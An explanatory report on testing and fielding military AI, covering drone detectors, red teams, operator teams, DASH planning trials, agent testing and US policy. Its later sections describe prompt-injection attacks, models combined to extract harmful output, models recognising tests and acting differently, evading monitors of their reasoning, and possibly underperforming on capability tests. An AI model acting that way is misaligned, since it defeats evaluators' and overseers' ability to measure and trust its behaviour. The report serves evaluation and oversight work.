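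With milder shifts, abstention depended mainly on the effective sample size. The method abstained on at most 1% of cases when the effective sample size was above 120, but on 76% when it was 7. Using the exact weights instead of estimates did not help. Lawal and colleagues also found that coverage on new engines dropped by 2 to 6 points if they split data from the same engine between training and calibration.

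*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) applied a similar method to robot control software, with a 5% limit on violations. The limit held in four scenarios but failed when a parameter, σ, moved outside the calibrated range. The median violation rate was 5.4% at σ = 0.21 and 11.2% at σ = 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating over a slightly wider range than expected in use.

### Rare, severe failures

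All these bounds apply to averages or to a stated share of cases. A detector may be acceptable even if it misses one drone in ten, but one attack on a friendly aircraft in 10,000 flights may be too many for an interceptor. Testers therefore need to count severe failures separately. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent flights without such a failure, and the result applies only to the conditions of those flights.

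A small transfer distance offers little protection against rare but serious failures. Suppose missions include a situation that the tests lacked and that occurs once in 1,000 flights. This adds a Hellinger distance of only about 0.02, which is too small to notice in most samples, and it can change the average success rate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Yet if the interceptor always attacks a friendly aircraft in that situation, it will make about ten such attacks in 10,000 flights.

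Near misses can be used to estimate the rate of failures too rare to observe. Suppose that in 1,000 test flights the interceptor came within 200 metres of a friendly aircraft 100 times, within 150 metres ten times and within 100 metres once. Each reduction of 50 metres makes the event ten times rarer. If the pattern continues down to zero distance, a collision happens once in 100,000 flights.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines forecasts of this kind, which extend a straight line through the most dangerous test results. Schwarzer and Niekum used them to predict the highest probability that a language model would begin its reply to a toxic message with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This may be because risk does not keep falling at the same rate, or because actual use includes a rare kind of case that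 the tests lack.

The interceptor could have the second problem. If a friendly aircraft's identification transponder fails on one flight in 5,000 and the interceptor then always attacks, the true rate is at least 20 times the forecast. The chance that 1,000 tests include no transponder failure is 82%, and near misses on the other flights would not reveal the danger.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training a model so that forecasts of its worst behaviour become more accurate. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60. The training changes the model, so a military user would have to repeat any tests run before it.

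Testers can stage a known rare hazard instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose they stage 300 encounters with an aircraft whose transponder has failed, using a simulator or an unarmed interceptor, and the system never attacks. The 95% upper limit on the attack rate in such encounters is then 1%. If these encounters occur on one flight in 5,000, the upper limit for attacks caused by this hazard is two per million flights, provided that the staged encounters are realistic. Testers would need about 1.5 million ordinary flights without such an attack to support the same limit. The calculation covers only this hazard, and testers cannot stage hazards that engineers have not identified.

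## Adversaries, operators and AI agents that change between test and use

The calculations so far treat the enemy as a condition that occurs with a certain frequency, like the weather. They also assume that a system performs the same no matter who operates it or how long it has been running. Both assumptions can fail even when the test range matches the mission in every physical respect.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

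If missions have the visibility that planners expect, the invented drone detector should find about 76% of drones in the tested conditions. If the opponent can always attack in low visibility, the relevant rate is the 40% it found in those conditions. The lower confidence limit for low visibility is 8%, because it is based on 20 runs. Forty more low-visibility trials with the same success rate would raise that limit to about 22%, but forty more high-visibility trials would not raise it.

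The opponent can find this weakness without knowing anything about the detector. Suppose it sends 100 drones in high visibility and 100 in low visibility, and about 5 of the first group and 60 of the second get through. If the opponent then copies the flights that succeeded, 60 of every 65 later flights (92%) will be in low visibility. Mission shares that were accurate could therefore be badly wrong a week later.

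A force can prepare for this by comparing systems on their worst condition as well as their average. Suppose another version of the detector does slightly worse in good visibility but better in bad:

| Version | High | Medium | Low | Expected mix | Worst condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 95% | 80% | 40% | 76% | 40% |
| Alternative | 85% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 60% |

The current version is better on the expected mix, but the alternative becomes better once the opponent can force low visibility on more than about a tenth of flights. Planning for the worst case may still be too cautious, since haze also hampers the cameras on the opponent's drones.

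Buying more copies of a detector helps less than it would if each copy failed independently. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warn in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018) that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly all at once. If four detectors along a route each miss 60% of drones independently, a drone evades all four 13% of the time. If the detectors share a blind spot and see the drone under the same conditions, the drone could evade all four up to 60% of the time.

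The opponent may also invent a condition that no tester has tried, such as a new decoy. Sparrow and colleagues argue that sampling situations at random will not work for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur, "even in the absence of an adversary". They recommend searching instead for situations in which the system fails.

### What red teams and worst-case design recover

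A red team plays the opponent and tries to make the system fail. Each successful attack proves that a weakness exists and gives some idea of how much effort it takes to find. Testers can then add the attack to their list of conditions, stage it repeatedly and measure the failure rate. But because a red team looks for failures, the share of its attacks that succeed does not predict how often the system will fail on missions. A failed search also does not prove that the system has no weaknesses.

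Comparing the flaws found by two teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many remain hidden. Suppose one team finds 12 flaws and the other 10, with 6 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it may have found about half of all flaws, which would make 20 in total. Together the teams found 16, which leaves about 4. That estimate is probably too low, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws, and a determined enemy may have more time and different skills.

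An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. In one test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a general-purpose AI model, the model succeeds only if it resists every attack in a series. Another test measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The average rate of resistance per query rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with the new model. If each query were an independent attempt, an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. With 1,000 tries at the new rate, the attacker would get through at least once 88% of the time.

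OpenAI trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker that it used in the hidden-instruction test, so the 99.79% may not hold for other attackers. In a separate test with fixed prompts, half the prompts came from an attacker not used in training. This is the same precaution as testing a recogniser at a site the developer has never used. A fixed set of attacks also goes out of date. OpenAI notes that older models did badly on these prompts partly because the attackers had designed them to defeat older models. The gap between old and new models may therefore overstate the improvement against an enemy who designs attacks for the new models.

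Engineers can also limit the damage from unforeseen attacks. For example, a switch that cuts power to an interceptor's weapon outside a set area prevents it from firing there, whatever its recogniser outputs. The evidence then has to cover the switch and the positioning system. Both are much simpler than the recogniser, though an enemy may try to jam or spoof the positioning system. Explosives provide a precedent. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the Pentagon fields them after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below about one in a million, a figure that tests alone could not establish.

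### Why algorithm scores do not predict team performance

Most military AI systems have an operator who can accept, ignore or override their output. *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) observes that many designs rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but that testers rarely check whether people do so. Testers also often neglect cases in which a person overrules a machine that was right.

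Both effects fit into a simple formula:

team success = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the share of cases that the machine gets right, o is the share of those that the operator spoils, and c is the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects. Helmer and colleagues point out that a 95% reliable algorithm can make a worse team than a 90% reliable one. With invented values for the operators, this could happen as follows:

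| | Machine alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 95% | 10% | 2% | 93.6% |
| System B | 90% | 70% | 1% | 96.1% |

An operator using system A gets a worse result than the system would achieve alone. System B might show its evidence more clearly or make errors that are easier for people to spot.

The operator's two rates can change between test and mission even if the algorithm doesn't. Research on supervision reviewed in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) finds that more automation usually improves routine performance, but people become less aware of the situation and recover less well when the automation fails. The time available to intervene is one of the strongest predictors of whether they can take over successfully, and often matters more than experience.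 A test with rested operators and one video feed may therefore overstate how many errors a tired operator with four feeds will catch.

A high approval rate is also ambiguous. Operators may approve 99% of recommendations because nearly all are good or because they have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues want testers to record which recommendations operators reject and why.

Measuring these rates takes many decisions, but Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to be tested with tens of participants at best. Suppose 20 operators each make 30 decisions with a machine that is right 95% of the time. The 600 decisions contain only about 30 machine errors. If the operators correct 15, the 95% confidence interval for c runs from 31% to 69%, even before allowing for similarities between one person's decisions. Narrowing it to about 5 points either way would take about 380 errors, and so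 more than 250 operators, although the software alone could process the same number of cases overnight.

Testers can get more errors by planting them. If a third of the machine's answers are wrong, the same 600 decisions contain 200 errors. But with that many errors, operators will soon learn to distrust the machine and will probably catch more than they would in the field. Simulated operators would be cheaper, but Helmer and colleagues say that nobody yet has a validated model of how people behave in human-machine teams.

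Tests should also include training and working procedures. Sparrow and colleagues write that a team's performance usually depends on how and when the people and the machine are supposed to interact, and they recommend experiments with real operators early in development. They also mention the Uber test car that struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018 when its safety driver did not manage to intervene.

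### The DASH trials

The US Air Force compared AI planning tools with human planners in three 2025 experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The task was to produce courses of action, which are plans for a military problem such as striking a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. The Air Force reported that in the first experiment, planning with AI was about seven times faster and led to no more mistakes than people made (Breaking Defense, *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, 2025).

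The second DASH experiment took place in Las Vegas in August, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in roughly eight seconds. The AI tools were therefore about 400 times faster per plan. But some of the AI plans would not have worked, and the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Claude therefore expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

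Checking the AI's plans reduces its speed advantage. If a person needs one minute to check each plan, generating and checking ten plans takes just over ten minutes, and the AI is about five times as fast as the human staff instead of 400 times. The Pentagon reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, far more than anyone could check in a crisis.

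The department says the software's accuracy is similar to people's. It adds that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. That estimate needs confirmation on new problems, because the developers had already seen where the tool went wrong. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with an enthusiastic official press release, in which a colonel said the experiment had proved that human-machine teaming "is no longer theoretical".

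In the third experiment, six companies supplied tools, and military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on the same kind of problems. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. People typically took around 19 minutes to produce a plan, while AI systems could generate one in under a minute, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

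Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the project, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under time pressure. Most participants had trained for air operations. They had to absorb about 20 pages of briefing documents and worked with unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they normally use. The company with the best tool, meanwhile, had cleaned up the spreadsheets and reworked the written material so that its software could read them.

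These choices suit a test of whether AI can help overloaded staff with a new kind of problem. They do not permit a general comparison between AI and experienced planners, who might do much better than 48% on familiar tasks. The 97% also depends on prepared data. A tool that receives a half-finished spreadsheet and contradictory radio reports on a mission may do worse, so testers need to record and vary the state of the data.

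Choosing the best of six tools can also inflate the score, as happens when a contractor keeps the best of 50 versions. If all six had a true success rate of 85% and each submitted 20 plans, the best would score about 94% on average through luck alone. Breaking Defense doesn't report the other five scores or the number of plans, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Ohlund told Osborn (2026) that the experiments were meant to find out whether AI and the companies' tools were ready and how good the AI was. The 97% and 48% figures compare machines with people, but a commander will mostly use people with machines. To measure how well people and machines work together, testers could randomly assign problems to staff working alone, tools working alone, and staff using a tool, and have judges score the plans without knowing which group produced them. Testers would also need to include familiar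 problems.

Producing courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning. If a sound plan required every step to succeed, and each step independently succeeded 97% of the time, only 67% of complete plans would be sound. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

### AI agents that differ from the version tested

An AI agent is harder to test than a tool that writes one plan and stops. The agent pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools, looking up information and often remembering earlier work. In June 2026, the Department of War announced Agent Network, which will use agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing.

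Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods can support such promises. They took 240 testing and evaluation practices from 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. From the descriptions of the methods, they identified eight assumptions that established testing makes:

| Assumption | How agents weaken it |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide behaviour into classes and sample each one | Agents devise their own actions, and similar-looking actions can have very different effects |
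| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | Agents choose which sources to consult |
| The set of connected tools and platforms is fixed | New tools and agents can join after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one run to another |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory can alter behaviour while the software version stays the same |
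| The objective stays fixed | Agents reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents respond to each other's output, which nobody specified in advance |
| An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Agents can be opaque, changeable and too fast to follow |

In one of the review's hypothetical examples, an agent that assigns units to tasks proposes moving a maintenance unit to another support area. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts outputs by type would class both as "reassign a unit" and might test only the first, although the second could be disastrous.

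In another example, an agent keeps a picture of nearby ships in memory while the officers on watch change. It passes on its own guesses along with actual sightings, without marking which are which. The stored guesses now influence what the agent does, but the usual rules do not require a retest because the software is the same as in the test.

Tests of single agents can also miss failures that occur when several models work together, even if each model rarely fails alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained harmful output 43% of the time by combining two models, while each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker combined the models on purpose, so the 43% does not predict how often a military team of agents would fail.

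They conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave acceptably in the field. Narrower claims may be possible if the methods for testing them mature.

**The agent works within a limited mission.** Developers of self-driving cars define the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself, and draw their tests from that range. A military force could similarly approve an agent only for planning supply convoys in one region. The limits of command work are harder to define than those of driving, because the enemy tries to change the situation.

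**The agent reaches its answers by acceptable steps.** Testers record every source the agent consults and every tool it uses, and check these steps as well as the final answer. This would catch a sound plan that the agent reached by opening a forbidden database. Reading thousands of records is slow, so some testers use another AI model as a judge. But in one study that the review cites, changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore consider such judges better suited to finding suspicious runs than to certifying a system.

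A separate program checks each action before the agent carries it out and blocks certain actions that lack permission. For example, it could block any order to move a protecting unit unless an officer has approved it. Testers can examine this rule without listing every plan the agent might invent. A vague instruction such as "protect the main attack" is much harder to turn into a rule that a program can check.

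**Variation between runs stays within known limits.** Testers repeat the same task many times with the same software, tools and starting memory. They can then change only the memory. Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 50 runs with an empty memory and in 30 of 50 with a month of stored work. The estimated drop is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 38. The age and contents of the memory therefore belong on the list of test conditions, along with visibility and jamming, and each level needs enough runs of its own.

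Random variation can also hide the effect of combining agents. In a study that Richard and colleagues cite, the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs. The review does not assess whether operators can supervise agents effectively, because that requires experiments with people and a stable baseline for the agent's behaviour.

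The review's reasoning is plausible, but Richard and colleagues infer most of the weaknesses from how agents and test methods work, without testing military agents. Classified programmes may already have better test methods. The review therefore gives evaluators good reasons to look for these weaknesses but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

### Models that recognise a test

Some AI models can tell when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. If they do, the outcome depends partly on whether the model is being tested, which by definition differs between the test and the mission.

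Suppose a planning agent misuses its access in 1% of runs when it believes it is in a test and in 10% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of tests, the measured misuse rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. If it mistakes only 5% of missions for tests, the rate in the field is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.6%, about five times as high. The transport formula could correct for this if testers knew which runs the agent had recognised as tests. But they see only what the agent writes, and it may not mention that it suspects a test.

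Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025, provides evidence that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, the model openly showed that it suspected a test about 13% of the time. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals they associated with artificial situations, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, rather than prompting it to deceive the testers.

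The problem persists in more recent models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) states that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra", its predecessor. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes this passage and another in which OpenAI reports that the new model is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Such monitors are one of the main ways to find out whether a model has recognised a test. Together, the two results make it harder for evaluators to measure this recognition, which they would need to do to correct for it.

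The new model scored about the same as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. Equal scores would mean equally good behaviour in use only if recognising the tests had the same effect on both models. A model that recognises a test could also appear less capable than it is. thezvi suspects this happened in some of GPT-6.2 Astra's biological tests, but the evidence is indirect, and outside evaluators disagreed about its abilities.

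One remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that an older model, GPT-5.2, recognised conventional tests with a probability of 99.72%, and that this fell sharply when the tests recreated real conditions of use. OpenAI said the simulation predicted most risks accurately, but in one case the predicted and actual rates differed by a factor of ten or more. OpenAI used a similar approach for GPT-6 Astra, with more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks. The model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, but OpenAI lists recognition of tests among the limits on its results.

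Military tests contain many clues that they are tests, such as the name of an exercise, invented place names or suspiciously tidy data. An evaluator can run the same scenarios with and without these clues and compare the results. A difference would be a clear warning that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If there is no difference, the model may still have recognised both versions as tests, so the evaluator should also use records from real operations where security rules permit. A planning agent built on a large language model needs these checks, but an image recogniser that only labels vehicles probably does not.

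### DARPA's AIQ program

Generative models, which produce text, images or plans, lack guarantees like those that conformal prediction gives for simpler systems under stated assumptions. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) describes a program that funds research on this problem. The program's hypothesis is that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee when a model will or won't show a capability, and explain why. DARPA is particularly interested in generalisation, because a model that answers a test question correctly may fail on a simple rewording. The agency plans to work with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops US measurement standards.

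One product of the program is an open toolkit called MAGNET. The paper *MAGNET* describes how a researcher would write a theoretical claim and its assumptions on a structured "evaluation card". The toolkit would then run experiments on suitable benchmarks to check whether the claim holds.

For example, a card might claim that a model's score on 200 randomly chosen questions will be within 5 percentage points of its score on the remaining questions in 95% of repetitions. The toolkit could test this by repeating the random split 1,000 times. The claim allows the scores to differ by more than 5 points in about 50 repetitions, so it would be false for that benchmark if they did so in 120. It would pass if they did so in 40, but only for questions of that kind. Passing would provide no evidence about how the model handles an enemy's hidden instructions or a month of stored memory, unless the card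 and the experiments included them.

The paper presents MAGNET as a prototype. Patrick Shafto reviewed AIQ after its first year in a 2026 conference talk, *Combining theory and benchmarks*. The abstract mentions "promising avenues" towards guarantees but lists no guarantee that a tester could apply today. Shafto says that current practice offers "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". That is close to the truth for a generative planning agent that faces an adversary, but too sweeping for narrow systems such as the drone detector, whose performance an evaluator can bound under stated assumptions.

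## Turning the result into a fielding decision and keeping it current

The lower bound for the hypothetical drone detector was 42%, after allowing for chance and for rates up to 10 points worse in the field. A commander who sees only "42%" cannot tell which software the figure describes, whether it covers snow, or whether it will still hold in spring. The evaluator has to report the conditions under which the figure holds along with the figure itself.

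### A transfer claim for the drone detector

Suppose a base needs to find at least 40% of the small drones that approach it this winter. A usable statement could fit on one page:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds at least 42% of small drones approaching the base this winter |
| System version | Software 3.2, with the same camera, lens and contrast settings as on the range |
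| Operating envelope | High and medium visibility; in low visibility and snow, only alongside radar and lookouts |
| Invariance assumptions | At equal visibility, detection is at most 10 points worse than on the range |
| Bound | 42% over all missions, 60% within the envelope; the 95% confidence covers chance only |
| Untested conditions | Snow, new camouflage, several drones at once |
| Expiry | 28 February, or earlier if the software changes or a retest trigger occurs |

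The bound also depends on the expected mission mix of 30% high visibility, 40% medium, 20% low and 10% snow. All 42 points come from high and medium visibility, which make up 70% of missions, so the bound for missions within the envelope is 42/0.7 = 60%.

The expiry date is there because the weather shares describe winter, and because it forces a review even if nothing seems to have changed. Without one, old figures stay in use. According to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, the latest public test figures for Maven, a Pentagon targeting system, date from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Central Command has since used Maven with the language model Claude to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign, though nobody outside the programme knows whether Maven has caught up with the analysts.

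### The assurance case

The statement tells the commander what to expect. An assurance case gives the reasons for believing it, by breaking the claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each. For the detector, all five of these have to hold:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The range results describe this system | Version records, independent scoring | An update, a new lens or a different processor |
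| The tests covered the envelope | 120 runs in high visibility, 60 in medium | Most runs took place on a few similar days |
| At equal visibility, detection is at most 10 points worse on missions | Causal diagram, trials at other sites, records of similar detectors | New camouflage, or a larger shortfall at another site |
| The expected mix of conditions is right | Winter weather records, intelligence reports | Low visibility becomes more common |
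| The crew will notice if one of these claims fails | Daily log, retest triggers, a named officer who can suspend use | Nobody reads the log |

The last row is easy to leave out because it concerns the unit rather than the detector, but *White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that operational conditions can undermine assurance arguments built on testing alone. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, and requires a plan for maintaining it over the system's life.

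### Questions for a reviewer

Someone who did not build the case should try to break it. These questions find many of the common faults:

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Does the score measure what the mission needs? | It counts correctly labelled images, but the crew needs early warning |
| Could the developer see the test data or use them to choose a version? | The score belongs to the best of many versions |
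| Did the testers use the version that the unit will get? | The file calls later changes minor and contains no new runs |
| How many separate days and sites do the runs come from? | Thousands of video frames come from one afternoon |
| Why should detection at equal visibility be the same here? | The only answer is that the simulator looks realistic, or that ten runs showed "no significant difference" |
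| Which mission conditions did nobody test? | The list is empty |
| What did the evaluator decide after seeing the results? | An allowance that just clears the requirement |
| What would make the unit stop using the system? | No threshold, or nobody with the authority to act |

*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. It recommends that programme offices keep revising the measures with testers and operators.

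A reviewer should be suspicious of the 42% claimed for the detector, because it only just clears the 40% requirement. Suppose the reviewer then finds that the evaluator left out the 100 runs at the third site, where the detector found 60 drones instead of the expected 72.5. That shortfall of 12.5 points is larger than the 10-point allowance. With a 20-point allowance, the bound is 35%, which is below the requirement, so the base can no longer rely on the detector by itself.

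### Restricted use and staged fielding

The base could still use it in good conditions. Even with the 20-point allowance, the bound within the envelope is about 50%. The British Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) requires measures that constrain an AI system's behaviour so that the risks are easier to quantify, and suggests limits by place, time or function.

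A restriction raises the bound without improving the detector. Drones will still arrive in fog, so the base needs radar and lookouts for the other 30% of missions. The crew also needs a way to tell when conditions have left the envelope. They could measure the contrast of a painted panel at a known distance every hour, rather than wait to judge visibility from a drone they may not see.

Staged fielding limits the damage if the claim is wrong. At first, the detector runs alongside the lookouts, and nobody acts on its alarms. In the next stage, operators act on the alarms, but the lookouts stay. After that, the base reduces the number of lookouts, but only in high and medium visibility.

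Each stage needs a test that the detector must pass before the next stage begins. For example, the base could fly 30 drones of its own at unannounced times over several weeks, in whatever weather occurs. If the detector finds at least 17, the result supports a detection rate of at least 40% with 95% confidence. A detector with a true detection rate of 68.5% would pass about 94% of the time. Because these flights take place at the base, the evaluator doesn't have to guess how much worse the detector does there than on the range. The evaluator still has to assume that the base's drones resemble the enemy's and that those weeks resemble the rest of the winter.

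### Monitoring and retest triggers

Conditions are easier to monitor than outcomes, because the crew can record visibility every day without knowing how many drones the detector missed. Suppose the log shows that low visibility has risen from 20% to 40% of missions and high visibility has fallen from 30% to 10%:

| Visibility | Rate on the range | Planned share | Contribution (points) | New share | Contribution (points) |
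|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 30% | 28.5 | 10% | 9.5 |
| Medium | 80% | 40% | 32.0 | 40% | 32.0 |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 40% | 16.0 |
| Tested classes | | 90% | 68.5 | 90% | 57.5 |

The estimate drops by 11 points although the detector hasn't changed. With the original 10-point allowance, the lower bound drops by 14 points, from 42% to 28%. Within the envelope, the lower bound falls only from 60% to 56%, but the envelope now covers half of missions instead of 70%.

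The base should therefore act before low-visibility missions reach 40% of the total. Each percentage point of missions that shifts from high to low visibility lowers the bound by about 0.7 points, so the bound falls below the required 40% once the low-visibility share passes about 23%. The crew would need to log more than 1,100 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 23%. A jump to 40% is much easier to detect. A trigger set at 16 low-visibility missions out of 50 would catch it about 90% of the time and give a false alarm about 3% of the time, though runs of foggy days make both figures worse. Because a two-point margin over the requirement is too small to monitor, the base should either get more evidence or plan on the restricted use.

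The log has to include missions on which the detector found nothing, because the detector misses most drones in low visibility. After the change, only 28% of the drones it detects would be in low visibility. Fifty detected drones would include about 14 in low visibility, and the count would fall short of a trigger of 16 about two-thirds of the time.

Different triggers call for different responses:

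| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The mix of tested conditions changes | Recalculate the bound; restrict use if it is too low |
| A new condition appears, such as unfamiliar camouflage | Restrict use and run new trials |
| The software, lens or processor changes | Repeat a fixed set of earlier runs and test the new functions |
| Outcomes fall below the bound | Suspend sole reliance on the detector and look for the cause |
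| The expiry date passes | Review every row of the assurance case |

An AI agent with a memory also needs a trigger based on time or use, since its behaviour can change without an update.

### Why outcomes in combat are hard to label

To calculate a detection rate, the crew has to know how many drones came. A missed drone usually leaves no record unless it attacks or somebody else sees it. Suppose 100 drones approach, the detector finds 60, and the crew learns of only 10 of the 40 it missed. The crew will calculate a rate of 60 out of 70, or 86%, when the true rate is 60%. This error grows as the crew's other means of finding drones get worse.

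It is also uncertain which alarms were false. When no attack follows an alarm, the detector may have picked up a bird, or a drone that turned back. If the crew shoots something down, the wreck may lie on ground that nobody can search. When an attack fails, the cause may be the detector, the gunners, a jammer or the weather.

A second sensor can help estimate what share of drones a camera detects in the field. If microphones pick up 50 drones and the camera found 30 of those, the camera's detection rate is about 60%. This estimate is probably too high, since both sensors tend to miss small, distant drones. Flying known drones past the camera every week gives more reliable labels. Lockwood used a similar direct test for the Mark 14 torpedo, checking its depth by having it fired through a net.

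Even good records may be unavailable to the people who need them. The *War on the Rocks* article reports that the Pentagon often cannot train AI on data from its own operations because its vendor contracts do not secure the rights to that data.

### How the United States decides

The Department of Defense's manual on operational testing of AI, DoDM 5000.101, took effect in December 2024. It is probably still in force, since the operational test office, DOT&E, lists a manual on AI-enabled systems on its website. DoDM 5000.101 requires a programme manager to set criteria that trigger new tests after fielding, and it requires a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. Testers must enable timely detection of data drift (a change in the system's inputs) and support a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Each programme sets its own thresholds. The manual excludes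 generative AI, which the department is now most eager to field.

Other guidance also has gaps. The Department of Defense's developmental testing office writes on its web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, that testing should continue after fielding but that it has no formally approved policy yet. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI programme through the planning rules for buying software and found weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or how to manage a decline in its performance. Supplementary documents filled some of the gaps, but programme offices were left to interpret those documents in their own ways.

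Department policy has prioritized speed since January 2026. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, sets a goal of deploying the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. The strategy lists testing and certification among possible "blockers" and creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by law. The board can presumably waive any part of DoDM 5000.101 that no statute requires, since the manual is policy rather than law. At ten runs a day, a trial like the detector's 200 range runs would take 20 of the 30 days, before anyone had analysed the results.

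Hegseth's cut to the operational test office removed roughly half its staff, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from oversight, according to the *War on the Rocks* article. *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2025) puts the cut at 80% of the office's resources, which may include more than staff. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for standard testing methods, but according to the *War on the Rocks* article it neither funded the work nor named an office to do it.

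On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the answers from one official per project:

- six had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment
- four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI
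- three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment

The first answer is not necessarily bad, because a team that looks for risks will find some. The third is more worrying, because without monitoring nobody will know when a transfer claim has stopped being true. Still, some projects were at an early stage, and GAO did not select its ten at random from the more than 300. Even in a random sample, three in ten would be compatible with anything from 7% to 65% of all projects.

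The Pentagon AI oversight office that should help them is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. Its coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended giving the council a formal charter and addressing the office's staffing. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October.

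### Fielding fast or testing first

The Department of War argues for speed because it sees military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to give systems to operators, collect feedback within days and send out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. There is a good statistical case for part of this approach. Field results require no assumption about invariance between range and mission, and the enemy may change its drones before a long test ends. Delay is also harmful if the unit's current method is worse than the new system. If lookouts find 30% of drones, an imperfect detector that adds to their reports can still be useful.

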